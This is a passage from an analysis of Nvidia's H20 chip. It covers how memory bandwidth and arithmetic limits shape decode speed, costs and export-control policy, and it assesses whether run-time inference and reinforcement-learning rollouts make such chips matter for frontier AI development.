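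But developers can adapt a model to the chips they have. StepFun designed its Step-3 model to need 128 operations per byte so that it would run at similar cost on all of these chips. Meng and Pan (2026), in *GQLA*, modified DeepSeek's attention so that the same weights can run in two ways, one with a smaller cache and one with less arithmetic. They converted DeepSeek-V3.1 and ran it on eight H20s of a later version with 4.8 terabytes per second of bandwidth. The method with less arithmetic produced 22 to 35% more output. The converted model's average score on eight tasks hardly changed, but the model became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

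The H20 benefits from another common design, the mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. *MegaScale-Infer* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Mixtral 8x22B, which sends each token to two of eight experts. In a batch of 156, each expert receives 39 tokens on average, a quarter of what an A100 needs to keep its arithmetic units busy. Decode therefore stays memory-bound up to larger batches. By the same reasoning, if two of eight experts handled each token in the 70-billion-parameter example, the H100 would overtake the H20 at a batch of about 177 instead of 44.

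Zhu and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, also split the work between kinds of chip. At the prices they used, an H20 offers 3.4 times as much memory bandwidth per dollar as an H800 but less than half as much arithmetic. They ran the model's attention layers on H20s and its experts on L40S chips, which have cheap arithmetic and slow memory. This produced up to 1.86 times as much decode output per dollar as existing systems.

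The H20 may not have been the best choice for that workload, which had a median prompt of only 571 tokens. *AFD-Ledger* (2026) estimated throughput for one of the same models, DBRX, at that prompt length and on a fixed budget. H20s alone produced 66,100 tokens per second, and H20s with L40S chips produced 96,700. Replacing the H20s with L20s, a cheaper chip with about a fifth of the bandwidth, raised output to 148,100. Prompts this short leave little context to read from memory, so the buyer was paying for bandwidth the work did not need.

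### Measured speeds and costs

The most detailed results for the H20 come from Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company that uses the chip at large scale. In *Together with SGLang*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran DeepSeek-R1, which has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3, with 4,096-token prompts. Each eight-H20 server processed 16,500 input tokens per second or generated 5,700 output tokens per second.

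The measurements show the H20 reaching the limit of its compute. It produced 423 tokens per second with 12 requests per chip, 675 with 32, and 714 with 48. Going from 32 to 48 requests, a 50% increase, raised output by only 6%.

Speculative decoding, which uses idle arithmetic capacity, has the same limit. The software drafts several tokens with little computation and the model checks them all in one step, so reading the weights once can yield more than one token. Drafting more tokens raised the H20's speed by 21% for a single request. At 32 requests per chip, it lowered the speed by 18% because the chip had no spare arithmetic capacity for checking drafts that it then discarded.

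The nearest comparison for the H100 is LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), which used the same open-source serving software, SGLang. In its test, a server of eight H100s processed 52,300 input tokens per second and produced 22,300 output tokens per second, 3.2 and 3.9 times the H20 figures. At $0.80 an hour for an H20 and $2.00 for an H100, a million output tokens cost about $0.31 on H20s and $0.20 on H100s. The H100 test used shorter prompts of 2,000 tokens, which favors the H100, and the two teams aimed for different response times. Still, the result agrees with StepFun's calculation that the H20 is the more expensive chip for running DeepSeek's models.

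Slow prefill also uses a lot of server time. At the speeds that Zhang and colleagues measured, a request with 4,096 tokens of input and 1,536 of output takes almost as much server time in prefill as in decode. Ant Group ran as many prefill servers as decode servers. A company with some stronger chips could use them for prefill and leave only decode to the H20s. Prefill also takes a smaller share of server time when answers are longer. If the same request produced 20,000 tokens of output at the same speeds, prefill would take only about 7% of the server time.

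Ant Group's engineers returned to the H20 in August 2026 with a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights. They used a version of the chip with 141 gigabytes of memory for decode. According to LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026), eight of these chips produced up to 271 tokens per second for a single user, compared with 384 reported for Nvidia's far newer B300. The B300 has about 46 times the arithmetic speed of this H20 for the number formats involved, but only 1.67 times the bandwidth, and its reported speed was only 1.42 times as high.

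Most of that speed came from speculative decoding. On a two-server setup, the H20s generated about 38 tokens per second without it and 150 to 174 with it. The comparison also covers only a single user, the case that suits the H20 best. With large batches, the B300 could use much more of its computing power.

The same tests give output for larger batches:

| Context per request | Requests per chip | Output per chip (tokens per second) | Cost per million output tokens at $0.80 an hour |
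|---|---|---|---|
| 4K tokens | 1 | 75 | $2.95 |
| 4K tokens | 32 | 703 | $0.32 |
| 1M tokens | 1 | 67 | $3.33 |
| 1M tokens | 4 | 177 | $1.25 |

The cost estimates are probably too low, since StepFun's price was for the 96-gigabyte version. With one request per chip, extending the context from 4,000 to a million tokens slowed decode by only 11%. DeepSeek has compressed the cache so much that reading a long context takes little time, but the cache still takes up memory, and at a million tokens each chip had room for only four requests. For this model, the H20's memory capacity matters at least as much as its bandwidth.

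### How far a bandwidth limit would slow decode

An export rule that limits arithmetic does little to slow decode, the stage when a model generates text. Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, searched for the best designs that the US rules would allow. The best were 4% faster than a restricted chip at prefill and 27% faster at decode. They also found that arithmetic performance alone is a poor predictor of a chip's speed on a given workload. Adding limits on architectural features narrowed the range of possible speeds by a factor of up to 42.

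*SPAD* (2025), a proposal for separate prefill and decode chips, reports that removing half the cores of a simulated H100 made each decode step only 22% longer.

Limiting memory bandwidth would slow decode much more directly than limiting arithmetic. At the 1.7 to 1.8 terabytes per second that Jefferies thought the April 2025 restrictions allowed, the maximum decode speed for one user of the 70-billion-parameter model would fall from 57 tokens per second to about 25. To slow a single user that much by limiting arithmetic alone, the government would have to remove almost 99% of the H20's remaining arithmetic capacity.

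However, the effect depends on batch size. With 1.75 terabytes per second and short contexts, the H20 would become compute-bound at a batch of about 85 instead of 37. At larger batches it would still produce its full 2,100 tokens per second. A bandwidth limit would therefore hinder uses that need fast responses or long contexts but hardly affect a company that generates short texts in bulk. A limit on memory capacity would affect such a company more, because it would need enough memory to hold the larger batch.

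### The H20 beside newer chips

The H20's bandwidth was exceptional for a chip that Nvidia could sell in China in 2023, but other Nvidia chips now have more. The H200 has 4.8 terabytes per second of bandwidth and the H100's full arithmetic speed, so it is faster than the original H20 at both prefill and decode. vLLM, another open-source serving project, reports about 2,200 tokens per second from each H200 on DeepSeek's model, three times what Ant Group got from an H20.

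Blackwell chips are further ahead. In LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025), each chip in a GB200 system read 26,156 input tokens per second and produced 13,386 output tokens per second. Those rates are about 13 and 19 times those of Ant Group's H20s on a closely related model, though the prompts were half as long. Some of the gain comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which the H20 does not support in hardware.

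For Chinese buyers, domestic chips are often the more relevant comparison. Jimmy Goodrich, a senior adviser to the research organization RAND, said in 2025 that the H20's memory bandwidth exceeded that of any Chinese chip then available. The version of Huawei's Ascend 910B that StepFun analyzed has nearly twice the H20's 16-bit arithmetic speed, but its bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second limits it to about 23 tokens per second for one user of the 70-billion-parameter model. According to Wu's *H20 Back in the Chinese Market*, the 910B's successor, the 910C, reaches 60 to 80% of the H100's inference performance. Like the 20% claim for the H20, that single figure doesn't show how performance varies by workload. Huawei also makes up for weaker chips by using more of them, as in its CloudMatrix 384 system, which connects 384 of the 910C.

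A newer chip could have the same imbalance as the H20. Suppose a manufacturer kept the H20's arithmetic speed, just below the 2023 threshold, and gave the chip 8 terabytes per second of bandwidth, about as much as a B300. A single user of the 70-billion-parameter model could get up to 114 tokens per second, twice as many as on the H20. But the chip would become compute-bound at a batch size of about 19, and its maximum output on short requests would still be 2,100 tokens per second. Faster memory would make such a chip better at quick responses and at long contexts for models like Qwen3, but no faster at prefill or at generating short texts in bulk.

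## Whether computation spent at run time makes these chips matter at the frontier

With many models, the H20 generates text at least as fast as an H100 when it serves a few users at a time or works with long contexts. That makes it important at the AI frontier only if running a model contributes to frontier capability, which it could do in two ways. A model may give better answers when it uses more computation on each problem. A developer with more computing power can also run more copies of a model at once and get more work done, including research on the next model. The improvement in answers is easier to measure, but the case for caring about H20-class chips depends mostly on how much more work developers can get done.

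### More computation on each problem

The most familiar way to use more computation at run time is to have a model reason for longer. The model can use its earlier steps as input to each new one, so it can keep partial results, detect a contradiction and try another approach. This is all decode work, which produces tokens one after another, so adding servers does little to speed up a single chain of reasoning.

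In repeated sampling, the model attempts the same problem many times and a checking step picks an answer. The attempts can all run at once on different chips. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the checker recognizes a correct answer, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

The gain from ten times as many attempts depends heavily on p:

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
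|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |

A benchmark mixes problems of all these kinds, so its average score rises more smoothly than the score on any one of them. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave a DeepSeek coding model real software bugs to fix. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250, or about 17 percentage points for each tenfold increase in attempts. Automated tests identified the correct fixes. On math problems without such tests, they chose answers by majority vote or with a scoring model, and the gains leveled off after several hundred attempts.

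Search combines the two methods. The model proposes several next steps, a program or second model scores the partial solutions, and the software continues from the most promising ones. This reduces the computation wasted on dead ends, though a poor scorer may discard the right path. Scoring with a model mostly means reading text, which is closer to prefill, so the H20 is less suited to search than to plain sampling.

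Reasoning models made these methods commercially important in 2024. When OpenAI introduced o1, it published a chart showing the model's score on a US high-school math competition rising from about 20% to about 80% as run-time computation grew roughly a hundredfold, or about 30 points per tenfold increase. Leading models now solve nearly all of that competition's problems, so the chart is little guide to how much a tenfold increase would help today. Such slopes hold only for a given model and only in the middle of a test's range.

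The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. It found that the best score grew almost twice as fast over a two-year period as over the two years before, with the change dating from April 2024. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. Because reinforcement learning changes the model itself, the faster growth does not measure what run-time computation adds.

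A more recent example of what a run-time budget can buy comes from cybersecurity. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test of GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai that anyone can download. In an offline test environment, it worked backward from published security fixes to build attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser. Each attack cost about $1,000 and needed no human input. At StepFun's rental price of $0.80 an hour per chip, $1,000 would pay for an eight-H20 server for about six and a half days. The researchers could not do the same with Chrome, but suggested that better prompting or a stronger model might change that.

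### More copies at once

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimated for Epoch AI that capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity rose 2.6-fold. The estimate combines chip sales data with an index of how well each chip runs models. The index covers memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*).

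The ratio of 4.6 to 2.6 suggests that an average unit of arithmetic became about 1.8 times as useful for running agents. Memory bandwidth probably contributed, since newer chips have much more of it. But the index also reflects links between chips, and an 8-bit measure leaves out newer chips' faster 4-bit arithmetic. The 1.8 is therefore evidence that arithmetic alone is a poor measure of inference capacity, but weaker evidence that bandwidth in particular accounts for the difference.

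Estimates of the H20's computing power depend heavily on the measure used. Epoch AI often counts computing power in H100-equivalents. A million H20s equal about 150,000 H100s by 8-bit arithmetic but about 1.19 million by memory bandwidth, nearly eight times as many. Memory bandwidth is the right measure for a model like Llama 3 70B with one user per chip, while 8-bit arithmetic is the right measure for prefill and for large batches of short requests.

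Bogaart and colleagues report that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to China and 72% to the United States. If that count measures arithmetic speed, it understates how many agents China's H20s could run.

Agents also use chips differently from chatbots. An agent working on a program may call the model dozens of times, and each call adds a little text to a long record of files, commands and results. If the software keeps the key-value cache between calls, the chip has to process only the new text each time rather than the whole record. Suppose an agent makes 50 calls while its context grows steadily to 100,000 tokens. Keeping the cache would cut the number of tokens processed in prefill from about 2.5 million to 100,000.

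Caching avoids much of the prefill, which helps a chip with weak arithmetic, but the cache takes up memory. SemiAnalysis found that long agent conversations strain HBM capacity and force operators to move parts of the cache to slower memory or to disk. The H20 has more HBM than the H100, especially in its 141-gigabyte version, so it is better suited to running agents than to answering single questions with long prompts.

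Estimates of how many agents the world's chips could support vary too widely to support firm conclusions. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly two billion in the near future, assuming that they run on cheap models. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated about 7 million digital workers for OpenAI alone, but only about 100,000 when it used a comparison with the computing power of the human brain. It also cautioned that many human tasks were beyond the AI systems of the time, however much inference they used.

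### Inference as an input to AI research

AI research would be the most consequential work for these agents, because better models could then help build still better ones. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look so far at whether this is happening. METR is an independent organization that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic develops the Claude models.

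METR spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal performance data, training computation, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

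The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis. But METR saw that evidence and was free to publish its main conclusions.

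Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated from this figure that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, which is doubtful when a model writes it. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

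These findings support the claim that inference now contributes to frontier research, because AI assistance requires running models. They do not show how the contribution changes with the amount of inference. Anthropic's researchers had both more chips and better models than a year earlier, and the better models may account for most of the gain.

Researchers' spending gives some idea of how much computation is used at run time. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* puts average use at OpenAI at about $600 per researcher per day. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that these researchers' spending on coding agents, at the prices outside customers pay, had recently doubled about every month.

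Even so, this use takes few chips. If 40% of the price is profit margin, the figure Epoch AI uses for Anthropic in 2025, the remaining $360 would rent 7.5 H100s for a full day at $2.00 an hour. A laboratory with 1,000 such researchers would need about 7,500 H100s. It could do the same work on about 6,300 H20s if they ran small batches and got the full benefit of their higher bandwidth. It would need about 29,000 H20s if the two chips' decode speeds differed by the same ratio as in the large-batch DeepSeek tests.

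Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents of computing power at the end of 2025, so coding agents for 1,000 researchers would have used less than half a percent of it. If the agents' use doubled every month, they would need all of that computing power after about eight months. Use can't grow that fast for long, but inference for research could plausibly go from a negligible use of chips to a major one within a year or two.

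### How developers divide their computing power

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and development (R&D) and serving its products in 2025, after giving more to R&D in 2024. Its figures for three other developers show a larger share for R&D:

| Developer and period | Spending on R&D computation | Spending on inference for customers | Inference share of the two |
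|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

The Anthropic figures come from press reports and are less certain than those for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that published accounts when they went public.

The training run that produces a released model accounts for a small part of R&D compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated its share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation performed than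 of the spending.

Some of that R&D consists of inference. Developers run models to test them, to generate training data and to operate coding agents, and reinforcement learning involves generating text. A company's spending on inference for customers therefore understates how much of its computing power goes into running models.

MiniMax and Z.ai spent most of their computing budgets on R&D in 2025, which is evidence against one common argument for the H20's importance, that Chinese developers need such chips above all to serve users. But both companies publish the weights of many of their models, and other companies then run those models on their own chips. Large internet companies with huge user bases, such as Alibaba and Tencent, may also divide their computing power quite differently.

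### Two developers with the same model

To separate the benefits of extra inference capacity from those of a better model, suppose two developers have the same weights and software. One has 1,000 H20-class chips, in 125 servers of eight, and the other has 10,000, in 1,250 servers.

The two developers would get equally good answers to most single questions. The smaller one can run 100 attempts at once, which is already enough to solve most problems that the model gets right 1% of the time. A very long chain of reasoning would also take both developers equally long. The H20 can generate at most 57 tokens per second for one user of the 70-billion-parameter model, so a million tokens take almost five hours on one chip. Faster memory would shorten that time, but owning 9,000 more chips would hardly help.

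The larger developer gains an advantage on problems that need thousands of attempts. If an attempt takes an hour on one server and succeeds 0.1% of the time, the smaller developer has a 12% chance of success after an hour and the larger one 71%. The smaller developer reaches 71% after ten hours. That delay may not matter for a math proof, but it does matter in a race. In the Firefox test, the model exploited the period between the release of a security fix and its arrival on users' computers, so an attacker who took ten times as long might miss the opportunity.

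The larger developer can do ten times as much work that divides into many separate tasks, such as serving customers, searching programs for weaknesses or analyzing intercepted messages. If the Firefox attacks cost the same on rented H20s, the larger developer could run about 1,300 such projects a week, compared with 130 for the smaller one. But few browsers are widely used, and the extra projects would be worth less once the attacker ran out of important targets.

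Research lies somewhere in between. Suppose half the time on a project goes to waiting for experiments. If a developer with ten times as many agents could do everything else ten times faster, the project would still take 55% as long, so the developer would move 1.8 times as fast. It could also use its extra chips to run experiments, but many of these involve training, which H20-class chips do slowly.

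Extra capacity would not make one developer's model know more facts than the other's. Both models would still fail at tasks where their success rate is zero and struggle with tasks where nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one.

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that if capability comes to depend on large amounts of inference at deployment, published or stolen weights are worth less, because whoever holds them also needs the chips to run them. The first human-level systems would also have a smaller impact, since each copy would be expensive to run. By this reasoning, control over inference chips becomes more valuable as inference scaling advances. Thresholds based on training computation become less useful, because two systems with equal training can differ greatly in what they do when they run.

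Ord distinguished this from inference that developers use internally to produce a better model. The effects of that internal use are harder to predict and could include a form of recursive self-improvement, in which a model is trained on the results of its own longer reasoning and the process repeats from a higher level.

### Diminishing returns and better models

Critics of the focus on inference point out that the returns diminish. If each tenfold increase in computation raises scores by the same amount, a country with a tenth of its rival's inference capacity would trail by only that amount on each problem. This is a good reply to the claim that inference capacity matters because it produces better answers. It is a weaker reply to the claim that capacity matters because it allows more total work, since serving the thousandth customer or checking the thousandth program may be worth nearly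 as much as the first.

A better model can also outperform a weaker one that uses more computation at run time. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) found that, for systems playing the board game Hex, ten times more training computation could replace about fifteen times more computation during play. For language models, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that a small model with extra run-time computation could outperform one 14 times larger on math problems that the small model sometimes solved. On the hardest problems, more training was the better use of computation.

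Computation at run time can therefore substitute for computation in training, and vice versa, but only within limits. Chinese developers could use H20-class chips to make up for a modest gap between their models and the best American ones. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, was six to seven months behind the closed frontier. More attempts per problem might close some of that gap on tasks that a program can check, but would help much less on tasks where GLM-5.3 never succeeds.

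### Commerce and falling prices

Another objection is that inference is only deployment, so a chip used to answer customers' questions or write advertisements does nothing to advance the frontier. This is probably true of most inference chips. Epoch AI estimates that the leading laboratories do not use most of the world's AI computing power, and much of the rest runs models well behind the best.

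The objection is weaker for a frontier developer's own chips. Revenue from customers pays for research, and a server that handles customer queries during the day can run research agents at night. The METR assessment also makes it harder to separate running models from developing them. If researchers at a leading laboratory get much of their speed from its current model, some of the laboratory's inference is frontier development. The objection still applies to H20s at a hospital, a bank or a video app, so the argument does not cover them.

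Cheaper inference might also reduce the number of chips anyone needs. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, University of Oxford, 2026) builds a price index from 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and finds that quality-adjusted prices fell by about half each year. At that rate, a buyer with a tenth of a rival's budget could buy the same amount and quality of inference about three years later. The rate is uncertain because leaving out benchmarks that may have leaked into training data changes it considerably.

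Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models used enough extra tokens per task to outweigh the drop in the price of each token. Users have so far spent the savings on longer reasoning and more ambitious tasks, and OpenAI's researchers appear to be doing the same. Falling token prices have therefore not made chips less important, although they do mean that a fixed number of chips can do more each year.

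The best argument for skeptics of restricting inference chips is that research needs only small quantities of them. The five leading American laboratories had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If that was less than half of the world total, and China had about 10% of the total, then China had more than 1.2 million. Coding agents for 1,000 researchers, at OpenAI's reported level of use, would need about 0.6% of that. A shortage of H20s would therefore not stop a Chinese laboratory from giving its researchers as many agents as OpenAI's had. Inference also runs well in small, scattered data centers, which are harder to find and monitor than one large training site. Ord expects such data centers to become more common as inference grows.

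This argument will weaken if the number of research agents grows as fast as recent spending suggests, because a laboratory might then need hundreds of thousands of chips to keep up. For now, H20-class chips matter at the frontier mostly in large numbers. A few thousand more would make little difference to what a Chinese developer can do, but several hundred thousand could noticeably increase how many agents it can run, how many customers it can serve and how quickly it can work through problems that need many attempts.

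## Whether reinforcement learning makes these chips training hardware

In reinforcement learning, developers train a model on text it has generated. A developer that generates this text on H20-class chips is using them for part of a training run, even though they are slow at adjusting the model's weights. Researchers at Alibaba, Ant Group and StepFun have helped to test systems in which H20s generate the text and H800s update the model. For the same money, these mixed systems trained models 12 to 50% faster than H800s alone. The models were small by frontier standards, with at most 32 billion parameters.

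### One training step

Suppose a developer is training a model on math. A training step might begin with eight attempts at each of 64 problems, for a total of 512 rollouts. The chips that generate these rollouts process each problem and decode the attempts. In agent tasks, they also pause after every action while a program runs the model's command and returns the result.

A widely used method called GRPO compares each attempt's score with the average for the same problem. If all eight attempts fail, or all succeed, the scores don't differ, so the problem contributes nothing to training.

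To update the model, the training chips run the rollouts through it again, work backward through its layers, and adjust its weights so that the tokens in above-average rollouts become more likely. They then send the new weights to the generating chips for the next step.

Generating tokens takes less arithmetic than updating the model on them. For a model with P weights, generating a token takes about 2P operations, and updating on it takes about 6P (2P for the forward pass and 4P for the backward pass).

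generation's share = 2P ÷ (2P + 6P) = 25%

Generation's share of compute depends on the method. Some methods also train a second model of the same size to estimate progress and run a frozen copy of the original, which adds about 8P to the update and lowers generation's share to 12.5%. If the developer instead discards half its rollouts, generation doubles relative to the update and its share rises to 40%.

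Generation takes a larger share of the time than of the arithmetic because decode uses the hardware inefficiently. If decode runs at 10% of peak arithmetic speed and the update at 40%, in line with Somala's estimates, the times are in the ratio of 2 ÷ 0.10 to 6 ÷ 0.40, or 20 to 15, so generation takes 57% of the time. In their cost estimates, Denain and Wu similarly assume that chips reach 5 to 20% of peak in reinforcement learning and 15 to 35% in pretraining.

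Measurements are close to this. In *RollArt*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used 32 H800s to train a model with 8 billion weights to fix software bugs. Generation took 54% of each step, the update 23%, and setting up the test environments 15%. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) puts rollouts at 49% of the time, or 58% with long chains of reasoning. For answers of up to 16,000 tokens, the timings in *TAILROLL* (2026) give 62%, and *SortedRL* (2026) puts rollouts at up to 70% of computing resources. *RollPacker* (2025) reports 71% for a task graded by a language model.

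Gao and colleagues describe a larger, week-long run for Qoder, an Alibaba coding product, on more than 3,000 GPUs. The model was a mixture of experts with hundreds of billions of weights. Five chips generated rollouts for every one that updated the model, and the updating chips still spent up to 62% of a step waiting for rollouts. Gao and colleagues do not specify which chips were used, so the run is evidence of how much capacity rollouts need but not of the H20's role in supplying it.

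### Generating on one chip and updating on another

Many developers run both stages, generation and updating, on the same chips in turn. This avoids idle hardware but requires one type of chip to do both jobs. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *StreamRL* that StepFun built its own system this way but found that it scaled poorly, because extra chips sped up the update much more than generation. They instead put the two stages in separate data centers, using 32 H20s for generation and H800s for updates.

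*AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared three clusters of about equal cost on math problems: 32 H800s, 88 H20s, and 24 of each. Gao and colleagues used a wider range of tasks, including games and web shopping. They kept 32 H800s for model updates and varied the chips that generated responses.

| Test | Chips generating | Chips updating | Model size (weights) | Result of mixing chips |
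|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | 32 H20s | H800s | 7 billion | 23 to 31% more training per dollar than H800s alone |
| Yan and colleagues | 24 H20s | 24 H800s | 1.5 to 14 billion | At least 1.49 times as fast as either single-type cluster |
| Gao and colleagues | 64 H800s and 24 H20s | 32 H800s | 8 to 32 billion | 1.12 to 1.37 times as fast as generating on 72 H800s |

The gain comes from each chip being cheaper for a different task. Yan and colleagues found that, per token, the H20 was 2.72 times cheaper for generation and the H800 was 3.12 times cheaper for updates. They assumed that an H800 costs 2.85 times as much per hour as an H20, so the H20 must have generated text at about 95% of the H800's speed but performed updates at only about 11%.

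The H20 does worse on tasks with many turns. Gao and colleagues compared six H20s with two H800s, which together cost about the same. On math problems with few turns and long answers, the H20s took 49 to 79% of the H800s' time. On a game with 20 to 100 turns, the H800s took as little as 53% of the H20s' time, because the model had to keep reading new observations. The software kept the key-value cache between turns, so caching does not always remove the H20's disadvantage in agent work. Training was also slower when the researchers generated all their rollouts on 208 H20s than with either of two other setups that cost about the same.

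Splitting each rollout so that H800s handled prefill (reading the input) and H20s handled decode (writing the output) helped only a little. Rollouts finished 3 to 5% faster for a conventional model with 32 billion weights and 11 to 21% faster for a mixture-of-experts model of similar size.

Developers can also generate rollouts without H20s. In *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) used H800s with two cheaper chips, the BI-V150 and the A910X. Their scheduling software moves long rollouts to chips with high bandwidth and gives cheaper chips large batches of short ones. It raised output by up to 48% over the best alternative they tested. At the paper's listed prices, the BI-V150 provides about 3.6 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth per dollar of hourly rent, compared with 1.7 for the H800. The H20 provides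 5.0 at StepFun's earlier price of $0.80, which makes it the best value of these chips for decode.

### Moving weights and using old ones

The two groups of chips exchange much less data than chips that share a pretraining run. At four bytes per token, 1,024 rollouts of 20,000 tokens each take up only 82 megabytes. The weights are much larger but cross between the groups only once per step. Zhong and colleagues report that sending the weights of a 72-billion-parameter model over an 80-gigabit-per-second link took under ten seconds, less than 2% of the step. That link carries ten gigabytes per second, so the reported time is consistent with weights stored at one byte each (7.2 seconds) but not two (14.4 seconds). A trillion weights at one byte each would take about 100 seconds, which is tolerable if a step lasts an hour.

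Transfers can take longer in practice. Gao and colleagues needed 157 seconds to send 61 gigabytes between their clusters and load the weights onto every chip used for generation. They kept generating with the old weights during the transfer, so generation paused for less than ten seconds. After the switch, the system had to recompute the key-value cache for unfinished rollouts, which is prefill work and therefore slower on an H20.

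If generation continues during an update, the model learns from text written by a slightly older version of itself. This is a problem in principle because the update rule assumes that the current model wrote the text. Software can correct for this by weighting each token according to how much more or less likely the new model is to write it than the older one was, and capping the weights so that no token counts too much. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that such systems rely on nearly current data being good enough and go slightly beyond what the theory has proved.

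Experiments suggest that a small delay between generating rollouts and training on them does little harm. When Zhong and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on rollouts one step old, its scores rose almost exactly as they did with fresh ones. Gao and colleagues discard any rollout that began more than one model version ago. Allowing two versions sped up learning at first, but the model took longer to reach the target score.

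Tolerating old weights also keeps a few long rollouts from delaying the rest. In the Qoder run, the longest rollout in each step was at least five times as long as the average. If every chip has to wait for the last rollout to finish, most of them sit idle. According to *Relax* (2026), AReaL, an earlier system that didn't wait, trained up to 2.77 times as fast.

The chips that generate rollouts do not need to communicate with one another across servers, so a developer can place them in several data centers. A developer can therefore use H20s for rollouts without building one large cluster.

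### The share of reinforcement learning in frontier training

Reinforcement learning was once a tiny part of the computation used in training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) attributes only 5,000 of the model's 2.788 million GPU hours, or about 0.2%, to post-training, the final stage, which includes reinforcement learning. In May 2026, the software company Cursor released Composer 2.5, a coding model built on an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) reports that 85% of the total computation went into Cursor's own post-training and reinforcement learning. That figure includes post-training work other than reinforcement learning, and a company that starts from someone else's base model will devote more of its effort to later stages.

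The leading American laboratories publish less about this division. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so all of its progress over 18 months came from later stages. OpenAI's data partly support this. GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits reinforcement learning with much of the difference. But a large gain in capability does not show that the stage used a large share of the computation. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* argues that scaling up post-training is difficult because it takes a lot of experiments and high-quality data.

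Pretraining still matters. Anthropic's unreleased model from November 2026 predicts text much better than its predecessors, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心. But Anthropic has pointed out that an agreement limiting only pretraining would encourage laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning. Kaplan notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure OpenAI proposed for such limits does not reflect what a model learns during reinforcement learning.

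The same Chinese article quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 operations to train. That total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models may have taken more.

This total allows an estimate of what H20s could contribute. The estimate assumes that a developer spends 10^26 operations over 90 days, half of them on reinforcement learning, and a quarter of that half on generating rollouts. For generation, it uses speeds from the large-batch DeepSeek tests by Ant Group and LMSYS, which correspond to about 53 trillion useful operations per second on an H20 and 206 trillion on an H100. For pretraining and updates, it assumes that both chips reach 40% of their peak 16-bit speed.

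| Work | Operations | H100s needed | H20s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and updates | 8.75 × 10^25 | 28,400 | 190,000 |
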